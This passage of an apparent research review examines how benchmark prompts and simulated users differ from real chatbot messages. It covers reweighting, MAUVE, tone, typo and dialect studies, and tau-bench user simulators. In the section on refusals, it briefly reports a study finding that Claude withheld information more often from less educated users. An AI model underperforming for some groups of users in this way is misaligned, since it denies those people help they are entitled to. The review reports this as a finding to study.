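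Suppose the model fails on 3% of terse messages in real traffic, compared with 2% in the test. Its overall failure rate in real traffic is now 2%, which is 1.35 percentage points above the test result. The different mix of messages accounts for 0.75 points of that gap, and the higher failure rate on terse messages accounts for the other 0.6.

A model would fail equally often in testing and in real use if the input and settings were exactly the same. But "terse" is a broad label, and the terse messages in real traffic may concern harder topics or come later in a conversation. If the tester sorted messages by topic as well as style, some of the 0.6 points would be attributed to the change of mix. The rest might come from differences outside the message, such as the product's instructions to the model or a stricter grader.

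The split also depends on which set the weights come from. If the first sum uses the failure rates from deployment and the second uses the test's mix, the same 1.35 points divide into 1.25 for mix and 0.1 for behaviour. Both calculations are correct, so a report that attributes most of a gap to one cause needs to give its formula.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how behaviour changes only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. In one of their examples, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method first measures how performance changes between the West Virginia population and the kinds of people found in both states. It then compares the model's errors on those people across the two states. Finally, it measures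 the change between those people and the full Maryland population. This last step captures losses on people who were rare or absent in the training data.

### Reweighting a test

A tester who knows the mix of styles in real traffic can correct for a different mix in the test by reweighting the test messages, without writing new prompts. Each message in style g gets a weight of p_dep(g) / p_test(g). In the first example, each terse message gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 and each polished one 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. A test of 10,000 messages would have 20 failures among its 1,000 terse messages and 45 among its 9,000 polished ones. After reweighting, these count as 120 and 20 failures, or 1.4% of 10,000, which matches the failure rate in real traffic.

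Reweighting can't help if the test has no terse messages, because nobody has observed how the model handles them. Calculating the weight would also require dividing by zero. Having very few terse messages is nearly as bad. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were terse, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them failed, in which case the corrected failure rate would be 0.2%. A single failure would raise it to 6.2%. The only remedy is to collect more terse messages.

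Reweighting also does not correct for any change of behaviour, and it requires knowing the real mix. A company can estimate the mix from its own logs, but outside researchers often have to rely on WildChat. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's users probably lean towards people interested in technology.

### Measuring how far two sets of prompts differ

Prompts aren't labeled by style, so researchers also compare two sets of prompts as a whole. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes one way to do this, which is to train a classifier to tell the sets apart. The researcher labels each prompt by the set it came from, shuffles the prompts, trains the classifier on one part and tests it on the rest. If the sets are of equal size and come from the same distribution, accuracy on the held-out prompts should be close to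 50%.

With 1,000 held-out prompts, chance alone moves the accuracy by about 1.6 points, so 54% would be statistically significant even though the classifier could hardly tell the sets apart. High accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing which features the classifier used. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, the method almost always detected a difference between conference papers on different subjects, such as deep learning and neuroscience. A classifier that separates benchmark prompts from chatbot logs may also be recognising their topics. To test for style, a researcher would have to match the topics first or give the classifier only stylistic features.

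The classifier's output can also be used to weight the test prompts. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a test prompt an 80% chance of being real traffic, the odds are 4 to 1, so that prompt counts four times. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) describes this link between a classifier's odds and how common a message is in one set relative to the other. The link also means that reweighting works worst when the sets differ most, which is when it is most needed. If the classifier can separate the sets perfectly, almost no test prompts resemble real ones, so there are no useful prompts to give more weight.

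The other method is MAUVE, a score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) developed to compare machine-written text with human text. A language model first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. An algorithm then groups the texts from both sets into clusters. Two histograms, P and Q, show the share of each set that falls into each cluster.

The next step compares both histograms with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

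KL(P | R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j) / R(j))

Here j runs over the clusters. The divergence is zero when P and R are identical, and it grows when P has many texts in clusters where R has few. Using the mixture avoids the infinite values that could result from comparing P directly with Q, since one set may have texts in a cluster where the other has none. Each value of λ gives two divergences, one for P and one for Q. MAUVE rescales both to lie between 0 and 1, plots each pair as a point on a curve, and takes the area under the curve as the score. A score of 1 means the histograms are identical, and lower scores mean they differ more.

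A MAUVE score depends on a scaling constant, so it needs a baseline, such as the score for two random samples from the same log. A score of 0.5 does not mean that half the prompts overlap. Neither MAUVE nor a classifier measures whether a difference affects how well the model answers. If every prompt in one set ended with a full stop and none in the other did, a classifier could separate them perfectly, though the model might answer both equally well.

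### Prompts from different months, users and regions

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applied MAUVE to real messages and also looked for an effect on model performance. It used the opening message and ChatGPT's reply from about 479,000 English conversations in WildChat, divided by date, region, and user group. The user groups were based on how early people started using the site and how many prompts they sent per day.

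They built 27 training sets from these divisions and fine-tuned three small open models on each, which means they trained the existing models further on those examples. This made 81 models. In each of 192 settings, two models answered the same prompts. One was trained on data from the same period, group or region as the prompts, and the other on data from a different one. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

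| Prompts divided by | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples from the log scored 0.96, so the prompts clearly differ along all three lines. Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", which means that the mismatched model lost 73% of its head-to-head comparisons, not that its quality fell by 73%. A model can lose most comparisons by being slightly worse each time, and two equally good models would each lose some. In the comparisons by date, equal models would each have lost about 41%, so a loss rate of 44% is a small disadvantage.

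The losses also don't follow the size of the shift very well. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different dates, but the mismatched model lost about twice as often in the user-group comparison. One reason may be that the two models compared by date shared some training data, from the earliest months. Another may be that some people on WildChat send many versions of the same prompt, a habit *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) describes in extremely prolific users. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but the matched model may still have trained on near copies of its test prompts, along with ChatGPT's answers to them.

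Prolific users may also explain part of the very low score across regions. Both Pennsylvania prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print ask for a script about college sports, and one person could well have written both. Their example from Paris is in French, although they meant to include only English. The score therefore reflects topic, language and individual habits as well as any regional difference in style, and the study cannot separate them.

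The study varies the data that a model learns from, so it also doesn't test whether a benchmark of unrepresentative prompts gives the wrong failure rate for a finished model. For developers who run such benchmarks, its most useful finding is that real traffic changes within a year, so prompts that matched the traffic in one month may not match it later.

### Benchmark prompts and real messages

In two studies that directly compared test questions for search systems with real ones, the test questions were much longer. For *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) had a Google AI tool generate 1,851 questions from the web pages of a Warsaw university faculty, and asked students in a survey what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' 322 questions averaged 6.8. One generated question asked, in a full sentence, which administrative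 requirements students have to fulfil before they can register for another semester. The students' own questions included "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

The faculty's search system put the right page among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. The drop remained after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, so a different mix of topics does not explain it. If g in the split is topic, a change of behaviour remains, and the students' shorter wording is a likely cause. A system that always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, about the same as the real one. These figures leave out the 49% of student questions that no single page could answer, so they don't measure whether the chatbot would admit that it didn't know.

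*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found an error in the other direction. It compared real searches of the Danish national encyclopedia, averaging 7 words, with synthetic ones averaging 10 to 20. Ordinary search found sources for 72.2% of the real queries, so only 27.8% needed a language model to expand or rewrite them. Hussain and Nielbo say the synthetic queries implied a need for this help in over 90% of cases, but that overstates the contrast, at least for synthetic queries written as keywords. On those, the best method using a language model beat ordinary search by 32.9 percentage points. Since such methods found sources for 93% to 95% of queries, ordinary search must have found them for about 60%, leaving roughly 40% that needed help.

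Ordinary search still did better on real queries than on the test queries, probably because a short phrase such as "human anatomy" often matches an article closely. We therefore can't predict whether a test is too easy or too hard just from knowing that its prompts are too long.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 real opening requests to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark. SWE-bench takes its problems from GitHub, where developers report bugs to other developers, so the comparison is partly between messages to machines and messages to people. A language model classified 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark problems as formal. The content also differed, with 88% of the real requests containing little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

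Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the problems to resemble real requests. The average solve rate across seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points, and one model rose from fourth place to second. The drop seems to come from information the rewrites left out, since rewriting the problems casually without removing anything had no significant effect. For bug fixes, leaving out what the program should have done hurt performance most. A real user could supply that in a second message, but the test allowed only one.

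According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), patients often ask short questions in everyday words and leave out important details, while the medical exam questions used to test models are long, technical and complete.

Real messages can also be longer than test prompts. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) describes a benchmark built from selected real conversations whose opening messages average 366 tokens. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* notes that tests of story writing tend to use short, artificial prompts, while real users often revise a prompt many times. Shortening every prompt to make it realistic would make some of these tests worse.

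Benchmarks also tend to call for different kinds of answers than users want. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared the questions in a climate benchmark with about 6,000 questions that real users had asked chatbots. About 60% of the benchmark questions asked the model to look up a fact. That share was roughly 40 percentage points higher than among real users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. The benchmark mostly called for a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer, while users mostly wanted paragraphs or lists. These differences remained among questions about atmospheric science alone, so topic doesn't fully explain them. The chatbot questions closely resembled questions people had asked each other on Reddit, which suggests that the mismatch comes from how people write benchmarks rather than how they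 address machines.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared a model's accuracy when tested alone with the accuracy of people who used it to answer the same questions. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the model alone had to reply with a single letter, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. Letting it answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points, so the answer format accounted for much of the original difference.

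The remaining difference has several possible sources, including how people phrased the question, how many messages they sent and whether they accepted the answer. Phrasing appears to matter. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but that people using it got wrong. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, and in most of them the user's first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. Many users left out information the problem required. GPT-4o's lead over a much smaller model also depended on the test. It was 25 points when each model answered freely by itself, but less than 10 when people used them.

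Comparisons of spelling and grammar are harder to find. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, reports spelling errors in 9% of the questions that users typed themselves, but it doesn't give a comparable figure for a benchmark. A test with a misspelling in every prompt could measure how often a model fails on misspelled messages. But to estimate that chatbot's overall failure rate, only 9% of the test prompts should contain misspellings.

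## How much a model's answers depend on the user's phrasing

Whether unrealistic wording distorts a test depends on the model's sensitivity, or how much its behaviour changes when a message's style changes but its meaning does not.

### Sending one request in two styles

Researchers usually measure sensitivity to phrasing by rewriting each request in another style and sending both versions to the same model. Comparing the two answers to each request controls for some requests being harder than others.

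Suppose a model answers 500 questions, each phrased once politely and once bluntly. With the blunt phrasing, 20 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The accuracy used to compare benchmark scores falls by only one percentage point, but 7% of the answers have changed, which matters to someone relying on a single answer.

Rewriting a message in a different style can easily change its meaning too. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to make patients' messages sound less certain. "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash", which could mean that the patient isn't sure there is a rash, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that differently.

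*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The researchers asked models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat that are both out in the rain. They kept a paraphrase only if two judges both accepted it. Across 262 prompts, the remaining paraphrases caused no statistically reliable shift in the answers of any of the four models. These were ordinary paraphrases, however, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of rude or very terse wording.

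Rewrites can also be unlike what people write. Gourabathina and colleagues made typos by inserting or replacing letters at random, as in "pastV feWw days". People more often leave letters out, swap them or hit a neighbouring key. Language models tend to make a style too uniform. Hussain and Nielbo had GPT-3.5 Turbo write one set of encyclopedia searches as keywords and another as natural questions. In the keyword set, 94.8% were in keyword style, compared with 40.4% of real searches. In the question set, 97.5% were well-formed sentences, compared with 21.0% of real searches. Zhang and Yu's terse rewrites were also more extreme than real chatbot messages.

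Finally, a model can answer the same message differently each time. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked them about the treatments. When the researchers asked an identical question twice, the two answers reached the same conclusion only 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive ("Does X work for Y?") and the other negative ("Does X not work for Y?"), the answers agreed 72.0% of the time. Without the repeated question, the researchers could not have known that the change in wording accounted for only about four of the 28 percentage points of disagreement in the second comparison.

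### Politeness and rudeness

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when the prompt was rude. The phrases they put before 50 multiple-choice questions ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite phrases and 84.8% with very rude ones.

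The four-point difference amounts to two questions out of 50. It was statistically significant over ten runs, but every run used the same questions. The result shows that the gap was repeatable on those questions but doesn't establish whether it would appear on others. An AI tool wrote both the questions and the answer key.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title, repeated the test in February 2026. The gap almost vanished: very polite phrases scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%. They also tested four models on 570 questions from the MMLU benchmark, adding extravagant flattery and threats to the tones. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used the same 570 questions with new phrases of similar length and told the models to reason step by step. In the earlier test, the models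 apparently had to answer with only a letter.

| Model | Accuracy across seven tones, letter alone | Polite minus neutral | Accuracy across seven tones, with reasoning | Polite minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3–81.3% | −0.3 | 87.8–89.0% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2–82.4% | −1.3 | 86.2–87.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4–90.7% | +0.5 | 87.7–90.1% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5–73.0% | +2.1 | 85.3–88.3% | −0.5 |

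The two large ranges in the letter-only test come from extreme tones. GPT-5-nano did worst on threatening prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on flattering ones. People who write to a machine mostly just drop the courtesies, so the difference between polite and neutral prompts is more relevant. That difference was never more than about two points, and for three of the four models it changed direction between the tests.

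Reasoning may have made the models less sensitive to tone. The gap between GPT-5-nano's best and worst tones shrank from 11 points to less than one, and threats, which had been the worst tone, became nearly the best. But the phrases also changed between the tests, and that may explain part of the difference.

Kumar and Dobariya emphasise that tone affected the length of replies, by up to 44% for one model, much more than their accuracy. But the rude phrase also told the model not to "give any extra text", and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question "carefully". Some of the difference in length is therefore probably due to the models following these instructions.

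*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful estimates of uncertainty, because it calculates them from differences between questions rather than between runs. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 multiple-choice questions in six subjects, each in a very polite, a neutral and a very rude version. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons within a subject were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. When the researchers pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, accuracy on very polite and neutral prompts differed by less than 0.8 points for every model, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude differences larger than about two points. Rudeness had a clearer effect on one model, lowering Llama 4 Scout's accuracy in the humanities by 1.9 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1).

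Effects may be larger on open-ended replies. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) scored 22,500 replies from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish on eight qualities, such as clarity and depth. Politeness raised average scores by up to 11%, but the best style depended on the language and the model. An assertive style worked best in Spanish, and a deferential, indirect one in Hindi. One of the eight qualities is toxicity, so a rude reply to a rude prompt would score lower even if its information were just as good. The study also seems to use different requests for each tone, with topics balanced across tones, instead of rewording the same request, so some of the difference may come from what the prompts asked.

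Politeness can hardly distort a test of multiple-choice accuracy. If "please" changed accuracy by one point, and every test prompt included it but only half of real messages did, the measured accuracy would be off by half a point.

### Typos, hedging and emotional wording in medical messages

Gourabathina and colleagues found larger effects on medical advice. They started with about 200 patient messages, some from Reddit and some written by GPT-4, and changed each in nine ways. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each reply recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or using a resource such as a lab test.

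The table gives the results for four of the changes, averaged over the models. The figures are percentage points above what the researchers found when they asked for another answer to the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice on home care changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording | 12.9 ± 4.7 | 5.4 ± 2.5 | 5.9 ± 1.9 |
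| Hedging | 9.8 ± 3.9 | 1.8 ± 1.1 | 2.3 ± 1.6 |
| Random typos | 7.0 ± 3.2 | 3.1 ± 1.4 | 1.8 ± 1.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 ± 2.4 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 4.6 ± 1.8 |

Emotional wording had the largest effect, but those rewrites also changed the content. One added "Oh god", which suggests distress, and changed "Is this a side effect" to "Is this really a side effect", which suggests doubt. The lower-case result is better evidence of sensitivity to style, because removing capitals doesn't change the words. Many real users also write in lower case.

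Overall accuracy, measured against clinicians' answers, did not change, so the rewrites must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced. A rewrite could still cause the model to wrongly tell a patient to stay at home.

In another test, the models diagnosed cases presented as written descriptions or simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points for every kind of change, whether the researchers added typos, removed capitals or swapped the patient's gender. Because such different changes led to similar drops, something else may have differed between the original and altered conditions, and the result needs replication.

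Doctors may also respond to style. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared the models with 36 medical students and concluded that style and gender cues changed the models' treatment choices more than the students'. They used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the altered one. But this measure also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that sent every patient to a clinic would score zero, the worst possible score, although its advice never changed. The models almost never recommended home care, so their low scores may partly reflect how little their answers varied.

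Typos can also lower models' performance outside medicine. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites one study in which natural misspellings significantly lowered performance and another in which a few typos substantially reduced it on reasoning tasks. The paper adds that most such research covers English, although Japanese users make different errors because of how they enter text.

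### Terse and underspecified requests

A terse request may leave out only courtesies, as in "paris next month. flights hotels?", or it may leave out information. Kim and colleagues' coding experiment suggests that missing information hurts performance but casual wording does not.

Chat logs suggest that models also respond differently when a request leaves out information. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) divides requests for advice in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M into six groups by how people expressed what they needed. Models gave a direct answer to 19% of the underspecified requests, compared with 44% to 67% in the other groups. The lower rate may be appropriate, since a vague request can call for a clarifying question. The groups also contain different people asking different things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

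Models often guess at requirements that a prompt leaves out. For *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), researchers wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of each prompt, and checked whether the output still met them. It often did, but not consistently. Model updates were also more likely to make the output fail unstated requirements than stated ones. A test that states every requirement could miss these failures. Stating every requirement in one prompt did not solve the problem, because the models struggled to follow long, complex instructions.

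Missing information is therefore a more serious concern than bluntness. People leave out useful details when they report symptoms to a chatbot, so a test whose prompts always include those details would probably make the model look better than it is in use.

### Dialect and non-native English

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models were less accurate on average when researchers converted benchmark questions from standard American English into other dialects. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points on MMLU for Singaporean and African American English, and by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

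Those ranges overstate the effect because they include only questions the model first answered correctly, so accuracy on them could fall but not rise. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would miss about half of those questions on a second try, even if the wording were identical. The study also found that average accuracy over all questions fell. That measure avoids this problem, but the drops were smaller.

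The converted questions may also differ from how speakers of these dialects write. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) criticises most earlier tests for using synthetic or stylised text, and uses recorded conversations instead. It examines whether models can recognise features of the dialect and continue a conversation, but not whether they answer questions less accurately. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses real tweets and finds that six open-weight models tend to continue text in African American English with standard English. This tendency was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Someone who wants help writing in their own dialect would notice this, but it does not necessarily make factual answers worse.

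Less fluent English can also lower the quality of replies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing and sent them to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy misspellings, but their replies reflected the user's vocabulary and the structure of the prompt's argument. The overall quality of replies differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. Some of this mirroring may suit users who want text that sounds like their own, but it is a disadvantage for those who want better English.

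Wording can also affect answers by suggesting who the user is. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, found that models gave non-native speakers worse responses, and that the gap grew when the model recognised or was told that a user was not a native speaker. Correcting someone's grammar might therefore not remove the whole difference. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes a way to detect such effects by adding the same yes-or-no question to conversations with different users and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No". This avoids the noise of sampling individual answers, but the conversations may differ in content as well as style.

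### Refusals and agreement with the user

There is much less evidence on refusals than on accuracy. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. The difference is between kinds of user, so it doesn't show that a short or blunt message makes a refusal more likely.

Yun and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether models agree with the user. Opposite framings lowered agreement between answers by 7.7 points in four-turn conversations where the user kept arguing for or against a treatment, compared with 3.0 points for single questions. The users' later messages included claims such as "My friend said X didn't work for Y", so the models may have been responding to an opinion rather than a style.

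Replacing technical terms with plain ones did not significantly change how consistent the answers were or how much framing affected them. But Yun and colleagues compared plain questions only with other plain questions, and technical questions only with other technical ones, so a model could still answer the two styles differently. Some of the simplified questions also lost information. In one, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" became "treatment after surgery".

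### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Older models seem to have varied more with tone. According to Dobariya and Kumar, a 2024 study by Yin and others found that GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 79.1% across eight levels of politeness, with no steady trend. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by about two points in the MMLU test, but the two studies used different questions.

High scores can hide a model's sensitivity to tone. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone on Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions, and Dobariya and Kumar suggested that more advanced models are unaffected by tone. On the harder MMLU questions, the same model's accuracy varied by 11 points across tones. Testing whether tone affects a model requires questions near the limit of its ability, because it will answer much easier ones correctly in any tone.

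Letting a model reason before it answers probably reduces its sensitivity to phrasing more than choosing a newer model does. But framing still affected the answers of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when they were given the relevant evidence. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that the scores of open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters still depend on how the answer choices are phrased, though most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions.

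The tone experiments published in 2026 tested models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show whether the strongest current models still respond to tone. The trend suggests that any effect on clear factual questions will be small.

Phrasing can have a small effect on average but a larger one for some users or tasks, and the medical results are the best evidence of this. Evidence from individual school and university subjects is weaker. Dobariya and Kumar found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy varied with tone by 18 to 23 points in its most sensitive subjects, but by only 1.3 points overall. However, they had just ten questions per subject, so a 20-point difference is two questions, and the most variable of 57 subjects would show large gaps by chance alone. To show that an effect is concentrated in one subject or group, researchers need to choose that subject or group in advance and test it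 with many more questions.

### Features with and without measured effects

The evidence is strongest that missing information affects performance, although this is a difference in content rather than style. In several studies, models gave less accurate or lower-rated answers to prompts in dialect or less fluent English, but the size of the effect for real users is uncertain because researchers usually wrote the prompts themselves or converted existing text. Emotional wording, hedging, typos and lowercase text changed the medical advice given by GPT-4 and models of its generation, but nobody has yet shown whether they change the advice current models give.

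Leaving out "please" has no consistent effect on multiple-choice accuracy, and casual wording has no significant effect on coding performance as long as the prompt keeps the same details. None of these experiments isolates how terse or blunt wording affects whether a model refuses a request or agrees with the user.

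## Simulated users compared with real ones

Developers can test how a model answers a question by sending it one rewritten message. Agents, which are models that use software tools to complete a task over several turns, are harder to test because someone has to answer their questions. Hiring people to do this for every new version is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model play the user. Some automated safety audits do the same.

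### A hidden goal and an automatic score

The best-studied example is tau-bench, a test of customer service agents for an online shop and an airline. Each task begins with an instruction that only the simulated user sees. In one task, the user has received an order and wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the user wants to exchange only the thermostat. The instruction also gives the user a name, a ZIP code and a personality trait ("You are detail-oriented").

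The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders. The simulator writes an opening message, then responds to each of the agent's replies based on its instruction and the conversation so far, until it signals that it has finished. A program then checks that the shop's database matches the one correct result and that the agent supplied any facts the user was supposed to ask for. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

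The score is meant to measure the agent, but it also depends on the user. For example, if the user forgets to mention the thermostat, the agent fails.

### The same tasks with 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 crowd workers in the United States to replace the simulated customer in 165 tau-bench tasks, with three people doing each task. They also ran 31 language models as simulated users on the same tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table compares the human users with GPT-4o as the simulated user.

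| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change the request or suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight, partly because the agent happened not to find the participant's account on the first attempt.

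To score each feature, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores about 48 for polite messages (100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3)) and about 7 for short ones, where equal rates would score 100. The researchers combine these scores with measures of how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. On the resulting 0-to-100 index, the best simulator reached 76.0, while people compared with other people reached 92.7.

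The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode". But the 14-point gap comes from the most favourable of 31 simulators, so a developer who picks one simulator should expect a smaller error.

A simulator can also sound quite unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap in success between simulated and human users. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the user, the average gap was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between different groups of people. Claude's communication style was the third least human of the 31 simulators.

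The study has several limits. Its participants were playing customers with made-up problems, such as a keyboard to exchange, so they lost little if they misread the instructions or gave up. Most spoke English as their first language. The researchers also tested five of the simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators ranked similarly in how closely they resembled people, but no people talked to that agent. The automatic score is also doubtful. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, so some of the recorded failures may be outcomes that a customer would accept.

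### Search, coding and writing

Simulated users are also wordy when they search for information. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared a prompted simulator with conversations from a yearly research competition on search assistants. The simulated messages averaged 37.5 words and the real ones 12.8. A classifier trained to tell them apart had an AUC of 0.88, meaning that, given one message of each kind, it would rate the simulated one as more likely to be simulated 88% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

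The researchers then tried to fix the simulator by changing its prompt. An automatic search for better instructions cut the average message to 11.0 words, but the share of polite messages rose from 21% to 39%, though only 12% of real messages were polite. Showing the model real messages as examples also produced the right length, but the classifier's AUC was 0.94. None of their prompts brought the AUC much below 0.85.

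The "real users" in this comparison were the competition's organisers, who wrote the messages for the test. They knew what a good search conversation should look like, and people with their own questions might write differently.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, started instead from logged coding and writing conversations in WildChat. They had a model summarise what each user wanted and gave that goal to 24 simulators. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how the real and simulated users were spread across them. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to MAUVE that is zero for identical distributions.

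Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246 in coding and 0.411 in writing. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated coding users, it missed behaviours such as terse, businesslike messages and firm orders, and added others such as greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding difference slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226.

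These figures depend on the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues compared the users' messages directly, the divergences were low for every simulator. They argue that shared topics and vocabulary hide the differences in behaviour. This is reasonable, since each simulated user had the same goal as a real one, but a model that writes descriptions may also exaggerate small differences in manner.

### Why simulators sound like assistants

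The most likely reason is that developers train chat models to give complete, courteous and well-organised replies, and a prompt such as "you are a customer" only partly overrides this training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o kept to the role of a user who had asked a quiz question. When the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer, GPT-4o gave one about 61% of the time.

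If assistant training is the cause, models without it should simulate users better. Naous and colleagues trained models on real users' messages and found that those that started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, predicted people's messages better than those that started from a chat model. A preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues had a similar result. More capable assistants were not reliably better at playing users in either study.

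The instruction probably contributes too, because it states the whole goal in full sentences that the simulator can copy, whereas a real customer has to put a need into words. People also type short messages like "Daiki Johnson 80273" to save effort, and a language model has no such reason to be brief.

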